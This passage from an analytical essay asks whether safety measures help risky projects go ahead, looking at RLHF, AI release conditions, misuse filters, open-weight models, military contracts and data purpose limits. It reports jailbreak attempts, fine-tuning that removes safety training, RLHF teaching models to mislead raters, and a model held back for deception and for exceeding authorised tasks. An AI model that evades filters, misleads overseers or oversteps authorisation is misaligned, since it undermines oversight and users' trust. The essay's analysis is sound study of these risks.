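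Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and consider three ways to resolve it. Safety might improve faster than the danger grows. People might limit the damage from a failure. Or the first failure might matter less than the long run, for instance because people learn from it. They find all three harder to defend than they look, partly because safety, unlike destruction, needs precision.

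Dai's argument needs a weaker assumption, since he doesn't hold that failure is certain. He values time before deployment because researchers can use it to solve the hidden problems, so he doesn't object to safety work in general.

### The dispute over human feedback

The longest argument about a real safety technique concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he wanted AI to do what people want. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

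Critics say this work made chatbots saleable. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's 2023 defence of the work, Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model. He guessed that ChatGPT sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, because no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

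Christiano replied that the technique modestly improved the quality of answers, and that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had built it for conversation and made it easy to use, at a time when few people knew how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 anyway. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

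The two guesses are less comparable than they seem, because Habryka's is about the whole release of ChatGPT and Christiano's is about one person's work over four years. Both depend on what other developers would have done, which nobody can test. Christiano later added that if the industry had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. But if someone else would soon have invented the technique, much of the good that Christiano credits to early work on it would also have happened anyway.

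Christiano's main argument for the work is that researchers have to solve simple problems before they can make progress on harder ones. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in how it might fail with a very capable AI. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. Dai answers in a footnote that even if this is right, problems that are even less legible may be safer and more valuable to work on. Christiano's point holds only for hidden problems that depend on visible ones, and many of the problems Dai lists, such as the effect of power on human values, don't seem to.

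Christiano also questions whether delay is valuable. He thinks that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then sped up more abruptly. He expects researchers to do most of the effective safety work when they can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so he considers an extra year early on less valuable than one later. He likens avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. He also does not believe that leaving superficial problems unsolved would force companies to look for deeper solutions, because they would find another quick fix.

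The four questions have these answers:

1. **Who held the veto, and on what ground?** OpenAI's leaders could have held ChatGPT back. Neither Christiano nor Habryka mentions an earlier refusal to release it on safety grounds.
2. **Did the safeguard meet that ground?** There was no known objection for it to meet. It made the model more useful to customers.
3. **Did the project go ahead because of the safeguard?** Habryka credits most of ChatGPT's success to it. Christiano thinks a similar product would have appeared without it.
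4. **Who could still object to what remained?** OpenAI's leaders. Neither writer names anybody outside the company.

RLHF is therefore a weak example of Dai's argument, even if Habryka is right about its effects. The technique would have sped up AI by improving the product, without anybody dropping an objection. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) discusses this effect and recommends that safety researchers report how much their methods also advance general capabilities. Trammell raises the possibility that RLHF also made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have, which would fit Dai's argument better.

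The researcher John Wentworth worries less that progress on visible problems will give people false confidence than that the methods make hidden problems worse. His main example is RLHF. People can reward only what looks good to them, so a model may learn to do harmful things that look fine. This could happen even if RLHF had no effect on when anyone deployed a model. Christiano accepts that some bad behaviour looks fine to raters, but points out that researchers can still train models without RLHF for comparison. He adds that RLHF gives researchers realistic examples of models misleading their overseers, which they need to study the problem.

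### Judgement in place of a rule

In the privacy cases, a rule often ended the check regardless of what the ethics board's members thought. No comparable rule makes an AI company deploy a model once its known problems are solved. Its leaders can keep waiting because they suspect they have missed something. Dai agreed with a commenter that the most important hidden problem may be that leaders don't realise they should wait for this reason.

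A company leader who relies on judgement can act on a hidden danger as soon as they understand it, whereas an ethics board would need different rules before it could refuse over insurance premiums. Leaders also have a personal reason to listen, because an AI catastrophe would harm them along with everyone else, while the hospital's board members might never pay the higher premiums. But a leader can stop worrying about a danger just as quickly when a rival is about to release its own model.

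## Misuse safeguards as the condition for releasing AI models

Several AI companies have published lists of the dangers that will make them hold a model back and the safeguards that will let them release it, so their leaders' judgement does not decide every release. Engineers who build those safeguards know which objection they have to meet, as the technicians at the hypothetical hospital did.

### How a release condition works

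A *release condition* is a requirement a developer must meet before making a model available. Developers set most of these conditions themselves. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The company tests a new model for named dangers, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and compares the results with a threshold for each danger. If the model reaches a threshold, Anthropic must add a set of safeguards before release. It also applies them if it can't yet show that the model is far enough below the threshold.

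Other leading developers adopted similar policies. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that these policies were voluntary.

The most common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, and 100 come from people planning attacks. A lenient classifier might block 90 of those 100, along with 0.1% of the harmless requests, or about 1,000. A strict one might block 99, along with 2% of the harmless requests, or about 20,000. The developer has to decide whether stopping nine more dangerous requests is worth refusing 19,000 more harmless ones.

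People also look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model or its filters into allowing something they should block. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers separately from the live conversation to detect these attempts. The second common safeguard is restricted access, in which the developer checks who a customer is before giving them a version of the model with fewer limits. Anthropic does this by exempting some users from its filters.

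Filters and restricted access work only while the developer controls the computers the model runs on. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training text so the model never learns it. That protection remains even if somebody copies the model.

### From Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first Claude model with the stronger safeguards Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the safeguards make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its files harder to steal. Anthropic described the measures against misuse as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

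Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but it could no longer rule out the danger they guard against. It had begun preparing them when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. There is no sign that anyone blocked the release of Opus 4 before the safeguards were in place, so it isn't an example of a veto being lifted because of a safeguard.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that it had already found thousands of serious software flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser, and he agreed with the decision (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco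 among the companies that got access so they could look for flaws in their own products before attackers did.

Anthropic hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months earlier the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient.

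Fable 5's filters cover three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a filter flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the others, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with some filters lifted, which the company gave to selected organisations.

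Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the filters for rewards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release", although it thought that probably no model could ever resist every jailbreak.

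The company also said it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", so it had the weaker model answer most questions about biology and chemistry.

### The government's objection

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

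The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Its earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

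It trained a new filter anyway, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The filter may not have ended the veto by itself. In the same announcement, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, dedicated staff and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended work already under way. The government may have cared more about them than about the filter, or may have accepted Anthropic's argument that the original finding was minor. Anthropic's account doesn't settle this, and Anthropic has an interest in how the story looks.

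### How the filters changed

A company can adjust its filters after people have stopped arguing about a model's release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocking of biology requests by about 85% in August 2026. Anthropic wanted the model to stop refusing harmless questions, but kept its limits on work such as virology and toxicology.

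In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests, states that ordinary users may have it look for flaws in source code. In June the government had suspended Fable 5 over a method of getting it to do something very similar. The change may well be sensible, since programmers need to find flaws to fix them and other models could already help. But anyone who accepted the June release because of a particular filter had no assurance that the filter would stay the same.

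The system card also describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had reached the lower one, CB-1, because it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic was somewhat unsure of this judgement and kept the biology filters it was using for Fable 5.

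On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable's safeguards allow the company "to make it available to all users". Organisations doing security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Three weeks later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. He said this had pushed back some launches (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The six-week delay in that headline was a separate decision and applies to training the next model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The pause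 on releases has no fixed end because it depends on when the filters improve.

The four questions have these answers for Anthropic's Mythos-class models:

1. **Who held the veto, and on what ground?** Anthropic's leaders, because criminals or hostile states could use the models for cyberattacks or weapons. In June the government also used a veto, apparently over cyberattacks.
2. **Did the safeguard meet that ground?** Anthropic decided that it did in June and again in November. The government lifted its order after Anthropic added a filter.
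3. **Did the release go ahead because of the safeguard?** According to Anthropic, yes. It had made safeguards a condition in April, before it had built them.
4. **Who could still object to what remained?** Anthropic's leaders could, and the government had shown that it could withdraw a model already in use. Neither had refused a release over surveillance, persuasion, job losses or concentration of power.

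This case fits the pattern better than most of the privacy cases. Anthropic said beforehand what was stopping it, removed that obstacle and released the model, which is also what one would expect from Wei Dai's argument when leaders understand the danger. There is much less evidence about how long Anthropic would have waited without good filters. Its investors wanted revenue and its rivals were releasing their own models. It might have lowered its standard after a few months, or kept Mythos for selected customers indefinitely.

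Rivals also limit how much harm a refusal to release a model can prevent. Suppose another company would have offered the public a similar model six months later, and that such models stay in use for two years before better ones replace them. Anthropic could then have prevented at most a quarter of the residual harm by refusing to release Fable 5. In the worked example, this makes p 0.25, which is too low for the safeguard to do net damage at any level of harm in the table.

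### What the filters leave out

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 reports that the payments company Stripe used it to make a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This benefits Stripe and its customers, but it could also mean that Stripe needs fewer programmers. Even a perfect biology filter on Fable 5 would not prevent that.

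Neither the announcement nor Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, mentions job losses. The product page does give the model's score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The score rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The company presents the result as a strength and sets no score at which it would delay a release.

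Its treatment of other harms is more mixed:

| Harm | How Anthropic deals with it when releasing a model |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tests, filters and restricted access |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests, filters and restricted access |
| Rivals copying the model's abilities | Filters |
| The model acting against people's wishes | Tests and monitoring |
| Malicious influence campaigns | A section of the tests for Fable 5.2 |
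| Surveillance | Terms in its usage policy and contracts |
| Job losses | No condition in the launch announcements |
| Concentration of power | No condition in the launch announcements |

Anthropic considers more than misuse. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes a long chapter to the danger that a misaligned model could act harmfully in high-stakes settings. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents in its industry. It released the model anyway, having judged that this risk wasn't serious enough to stop the release.

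Persuasion also gets some attention. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November system card, has a heading for the card's section on malicious influence campaigns. Tests for such campaigns can show whether a model will help someone run a network of fake accounts. They are less relevant to an ordinary advertiser who uses the model to write a slightly different message for each of a million customers.

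Amodei knows about the harms at the bottom of the table. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he warned that AI could disrupt employment and help people seize power. Leaders understand these harms but don't treat them as a reason to withhold a particular model.

AI companies have some good reasons not to withhold a model over job losses. When several companies sell similar models, one more release may add little to those losses, and withholding it would deny everyone else the benefits. A government can respond with taxes or retraining, whereas a company can only refuse to sell. Few people would want Anthropic to decide which occupations AI may change.

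Refusing to release a model can also make concentration of power worse. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, only a small group, including some of the world's richest companies, had the most capable model. Fable 5 made many of the same abilities more widely available, at less than half the price. In this respect, releasing it with a safeguard did less harm than a veto would have. The filter against distillation, however, adds to the concentration of power because it protects Anthropic's lead as well as preventing others from building similar models without safeguards.

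The safeguards also reduce privacy. Anthropic began keeping all business customers' traffic with its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread across many requests. It promised to use the data only for safety, log any staff access and delete nearly all of the data afterwards. By November it was planning a version that would monitor data stored in the customer's own systems. Keeping the records adds a harm, so this safeguard isn't strictly narrow.

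### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours because the model ran on computers it controlled or rented. A developer cannot do this with an *open-weight* model. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

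OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests, saying that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published two models on 5 August, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

OpenAI had removed some material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from the training data for its gpt-oss models and had taught them to refuse harmful requests. But its researchers assumed that an attacker would get past the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how they fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the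 web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to break into practice systems.

Even then, it did worse than o3, a model OpenAI already sold and had placed below its "High" threshold for both dangers. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was possible. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release.

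This is unusually direct evidence about why a company released a model, and it differs from the Fable 5 case. Altman delayed the release because of a worry about catastrophic misuse, which OpenAI resolved mostly by measuring the risk and concluding that the remaining danger was small even if the safeguards failed. The test did not cover how people might use a free and capable model for propaganda or surveillance, where an attacker wouldn't need a model better than o3.

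The researchers were right to expect tampering. In the same month, VentureBeat reported that researcher Jack Morris had fine-tuned the smaller gpt-oss model into a version that simply continues whatever text it is given and shows much less effect from OpenAI's safety training.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may be a longer-lasting safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material that could help with biological threats. An automatic search first picked out documents containing suspicious terms, and a classifier then checked them more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

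The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and were no worse at unrelated tasks. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biothreat text. That was more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood, all of which alter a model after training. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search engine.

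A later study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), suggests that larger models might benefit more from filtering. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the rest of what the model learned. Their largest filtered models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to match an unfiltered model's grasp of medicine. However, these models were still small by commercial standards, and medicine is only a proxy for the knowledge developers would want to remove.

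Filtering training data works for dangerous biology because such material makes up a small and recognisable part of what people write. But a model learns persuasion from advertisements, novels, sermons and family arguments, and a developer who removed all of these would have little left to train on. The same is true of general office work. Better filtering could therefore make it easier to justify publishing powerful open-weight models while doing nothing to reduce the harms these other abilities can cause, and the developer couldn't withdraw the models later.

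The evidence so far doesn't show that this has happened. O'Brien and colleagues trained models for research, and no company had refused to release them. OpenAI gave several reasons for publishing gpt-oss, and the data filter was at most one of them.

### The dispute over military use

Anthropic relies on its usage policy and contracts to limit surveillance. In early 2026, these limits brought it into conflict with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to an account from Fudan University, Claude had become the first leading AI model authorised for the government's classified networks, under a contract signed in July 2025. Anthropic ruled out its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

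The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in either forbidden use but would not let a supplier set the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

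The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced he would treat the company as a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the defence department. Anthropic later sued.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI ruled out the same two uses, as well as high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract excerpts it published allowed the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the kind of term Anthropic had rejected. The clause on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or the department's own policy already required human control.

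OpenAI emphasised technical control instead. It would keep the models in the cloud, where it could run and update its own classifiers, rather than install them on devices such as drones. It would also involve its own staff with security clearance. OpenAI argued that other companies had weakened their technical guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which it considered poorer protection.

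Part of this argument is strong. A filter might block a soldier's forbidden request, which a contract can't do. A supplier that keeps a model in its own cloud can also see more of how it is used than one that has handed over a copy.

A filter is less suited to judging the purpose of a request. It may detect a request to trace a woman's movements from her phone records, but it can't easily determine whether she is a foreign spy or a protester, or whether the analyst has legal authority to look at the records. If the law allowed the search, the contract as first published gave OpenAI little basis for objecting, whatever the filter detected.

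On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI also announced an amendment strengthening the contract. It prohibits intentional use of OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and mentions tracking people through personal or identifiable information that the government buys from companies. Data brokers and officials could still argue over how the amendment applies to neighbourhood-level figures. Such figures don't identify individuals, which is also why they fall outside many privacy laws.

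1. **Who held the veto, and on what ground?** Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude on terms that allowed mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It could not stop the department from buying another model.
2. **Did the safeguard meet that ground?** OpenAI thought that its technical controls and contract together protected against the same uses. Anthropic had not agreed to broader terms in exchange for such controls.
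3. **Did the military's use of AI go ahead because of the safeguard?** The published documents don't show that it did. The department had asked for broader terms, and a second supplier offered them.
4. **Who could still object to what remained?** OpenAI could enforce its own terms and filters. Courts and Congress could act too, though classified work makes it hard for outsiders to know when they should.

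The documents therefore show only that OpenAI gave technical safeguards a large role in an agreement with looser contractual limits than Anthropic had wanted, and then tightened one of those limits under pressure. Since OpenAI published excerpts instead of the full contract, outsiders can't check how much the agreement relies on each part. Competition between suppliers explains the loss of Anthropic's veto at least as well as any filter does.

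### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for a reason that a misuse filter could not have addressed. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

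A filter that blocks questions about viruses does not stop a model from misleading the person it is working for, so OpenAI had at least two separate reasons to hold back a release. Anthropic likewise limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to the essay in which Amodei announced the pause on releases. This is the clearest evidence that working filters are not always enough for an AI company to release a model.

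The refusal did not last long, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It isn't public whether the company would have kept waiting if that model had also failed, so the case is weak evidence of how firm the veto was. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to care about this failure. A business that lets a model work unsupervised for hours doesn't want it to exceed its instructions or lie about the results, so OpenAI's customers and its safety staff had much the same complaint. People who might lose their jobs to a model, or be watched with its help, are often not OpenAI's customers, so their complaints would not reduce its sales in the same way.

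## Keeping review of purpose when data are protected

OpenAI's customers can stop paying if a model lies to them, but the residents of the invented city have no similar leverage over the hospital that sold its records. They would have had a better chance if someone had to approve the purpose of the sale as well as how the data were protected. Research data services have required both approvals for about two decades, and some governments now limit how data can be used even when nobody can identify the people in them.

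### The Five Safes

In 2003 Britain's Office for National Statistics was planning a virtual laboratory where academics could analyse confidential records. Its staff proposed judging four aspects of each request, and by 2008 they had added a fifth. Statistical offices and data archives in many countries now use the result, known as the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, give typical questions for each one, which come down to these:

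- *Projects:* Is the purpose ethical and lawful, and what good will it do?
- *People:* Do the users have the skills and training to handle the data properly?
- *Settings:* Does the room or computer system prevent unauthorised use?
- *Data:* Is there enough detail for the project, and no more than it needs?
- *Outputs:* Could the published results reveal anything confidential?

The UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* explains that data owners approve projects "for the public good". At UK LLC, a British service that holds data from long-running studies of volunteers, each study decides whether to approve a project. According to UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework*, researchers get data only from studies that have approved their specific project, and health records only for the conditions the project names, so they have to ask again if they have a new purpose.

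Under the Five Safes, protecting the data shouldn't be enough to win an objector's agreement, because the owner can still turn down the project. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) places differential privacy under data and outputs, so even a perfect guarantee would leave the owner to judge the project, the people and the setting. The argument that safeguards backfire assumes that protecting the data does win the objector's agreement.

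However, owners may relax one control if they tighten another. Green and Ritchie show how the controls on a single dataset could vary:

| How the owner shares the data | Project | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open file on the internet | None | None | None | None | Very high (full anonymisation) |
| Download under licence | Some | Some | Some | None | High |
| Secure laboratory | High | High | High | High | Minimal (names removed) |

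Fully anonymising data therefore lets its owner skip the purpose test. An owner who publishes a file can't control who uses it or why, so the Five Safes framework's own website advises such owners to anonymise the data fully and "forget about the other safes".

Suppose the invented hospital had kept its records in a secure laboratory and let the data company work there. The company would have had to explain that it wanted illness rates for insurers, and the board could have refused for that reason. But one of Green and Ritchie's questions is about the benefit "to society or to the organisations sharing data", so a hospital short of money might count its own fee as a benefit.

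Another gap comes at the end of the process, when outputs are tested only for confidentiality. A public health researcher could get approval to map illness across the city and publish the map without identifying anyone. Insurers could then use the same figures for free.

In *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?*, Ritchie and Tava suggest putting the project first. They had usually told trainees to start with the people, but changed their minds after the Australian government consulted the public on sharing data between departments. Most of the worries were about purpose, such as who decides what is in the public interest and how to stop departments from reusing data without approval. Ritchie and Tava would settle those questions before anyone chooses the level of detail in the data. They admit that many of the costs and benefits are impossible to measure.

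*Not fit for Purpose* (2020), a critique by Culnane and colleagues, argues that the framework has no objective standard of safety, encourages box-ticking and favours governments over citizens. It adds that reviewers assess risk only once, although it changes over the life of the data. Green and Ritchie reply that "safe" was never meant as an absolute standard, and blame box-ticking on the organisations that do it. One British government body calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a label they consider meaningless. Their reply is fair about the word "safe", but an owner that wants a project to go ahead is still the one reviewing it.

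### Europe's ban on insurance uses

Legislators can also rule out a purpose in advance. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation, requires hospitals and other holders of health data to share them for purposes such as research. Public authorities called health data access bodies control access, and the European Commission's *Reuse of health data* states that people may use the data only for authorised purposes. *European Health Data Space*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the forbidden purposes, which include making decisions that harm people and offering them less favourable terms for insurance or credit.

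If the invented hospital were in Europe and the data company applied through this system, the access body should reject the application as soon as it learned what the figures were for. It wouldn't need to prove that neighbourhood pricing does more harm than good. The example's assumption that nobody with the power to stop the project acts on the other harm would then no longer hold.

The TEHDAS2 project is preparing for the new system. Its *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026) advises access bodies to check that a purpose is allowed, screen for forbidden uses and determine the necessary safeguards, according to the summary on Synapse Social.

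There are still some ways around the ban. Most of the rules on reuse don't apply until March 2029, and a hospital might still sell anonymised records outside the system. A company could apply to study illness without mentioning its insurance customers. The guideline also isn't legally binding, so access bodies in different countries may judge the same application differently.

### The American rule on bulk data

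Since April 2025 the United States has prohibited some sales of sensitive data, no matter how well the seller protects the data. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) bans or restricts deals that would give such data to certain countries or to people connected with them. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The definition of bulk data, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025), applies "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted".

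According to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Restricting Flow of Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* (2025), the rule covers health or financial data on more than 10,000 people, biometric data on more than 1,000 and human genomic data on more than 100. Sellers must add up their deals with the same parties over 12 months, so they can't avoid the rule by splitting a sale into small batches.

Selling the invented hospital's 300,000 records to a data company in Shanghai would therefore be illegal, even if nobody could identify any patient. The rule would not stop a sale to a company in Chicago, and premiums would still rise. The department's concern is national security, so the rule depends on who the buyer is, regardless of how the sale affects residents. If the buyer is in another foreign country, the seller must get a contractual promise that the data won't be passed on to any of the six countries.

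No technical safeguard can get government approval for a banned sale. Baker Donelson's *DOJ Final Rule Applies to Anonymized, Pseudonymized, and De-Identified Data* says that the rule, unlike most privacy laws, isn't mainly about whether the data identify anyone. Identification was still part of the reason for the rule. In the 2024 order behind it, the president warned that hostile governments could use other datasets and new technology to undo anonymisation.

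The department restricts some other deals, such as hiring a Chinese software supplier, but doesn't ban them. An American company may go ahead if it meets federal security requirements, which it can do partly with encryption or privacy-enhancing technologies. In those deals, a technical safeguard still removes the government's objection.

A rule this broad can also block harmless business. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, objected that the proposed definition could cover all bulk personal data, sensitive or not. The department kept the wording about anonymised data, although Ropes & Gray note that such data may be exempt depending on their purpose.

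### Purpose limits for AI models

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) also imagine a hospital selling to insurers. Psychiatric patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings for research, and the researchers anonymise everything. Hoping to improve treatment, the researchers train a model that can predict depression or anxiety from speech. An insurer then buys the model and runs it on phone calls from applicants. Alternatively, the insurer gets the anonymised recordings and trains its own model.

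The GDPR doesn't prevent either transfer, because both the data and the model are anonymous. It does apply when the insurer assesses a particular caller, but she may have to consent in order to get a policy. She was never a patient at the hospital, so nobody asked her about the research.

Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which somebody had collected the training data. These limits would apply to anonymised data too, and would bind every later holder of the model. A developer would have to:

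1. Find out why somebody originally collected the data, and check that the model's purpose fits.
2. Assess how others might reuse the model, including in ways the developer doesn't intend.
3. Register the model with a supervisory authority if any of those uses is high-risk.
4. Wait for the authority's permission before publishing a registered model for anyone to download.

The authority could instead require hosted access, in which users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer could then limit access to people whose purposes fit the model's intended use.

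This would give someone the power to act on harm to people outside the data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier don't want to leave that job to developers, who might falsely claim a harmless purpose to escape stricter rules. They also think ethics committees often miss the danger of reuse, because it can appear years later, perhaps after another company has bought the developer.

The data company in the invented city could avoid the limit, however, because the proposed duty on anonymised data begins only when somebody trains a machine learning model. The company just counted how many people fell ill in each neighbourhood. If it had trained a model to predict illness from addresses, it would have had to show that insurance pricing fitted the hospital's purpose in keeping records, which was to treat patients.

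A strict limit would also block good uses, such as using hospital records to decide where to open a clinic, which isn't quite the purpose for which the hospital keeps them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier sometimes write of "compatible" purposes, which would allow more. But they criticise the GDPR's own compatibility test because companies apply it themselves and its criteria tend to be arbitrary, so the authority they propose would need better criteria.

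The idea is hardest to apply to models that can do almost anything, because a stated purpose such as "answering questions" would rule out very little. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, writes that "intended purpose" is typical of product safety law but fits poorly with general-purpose AI. Some developers were already trying to reduce their legal exposure by excluding high-risk uses from their policies.

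Researchers may also worry about losing unexpected discoveries. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that controlling how people use the results makes it safer to explore data freely. They also argue that patients may be less willing to volunteer if they can't trust a study to keep to its purpose. They don't measure either effect.

### Proposals for privacy technology

Differential privacy and similar tools raise the same problem, because an organisation can use them well for a purpose that people would reject. Seeman and Susser divide the governance of differential privacy into two parts, one of which covers the risks that epsilon measures. They would have organisations publish the sensitive inferences that people could still draw from their results, and let panels of experts and people whose data are used decide which questions the system answers and how much privacy to give up. They warn that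 competing interests make such panels difficult to run, and that distrust of experts can deprive a panel of useful knowledge.

In the invented district, a panel like this might spend months negotiating epsilon down from 1 to 0.1, and the count of ill residents would still be accurate enough for the insurer to raise premiums.

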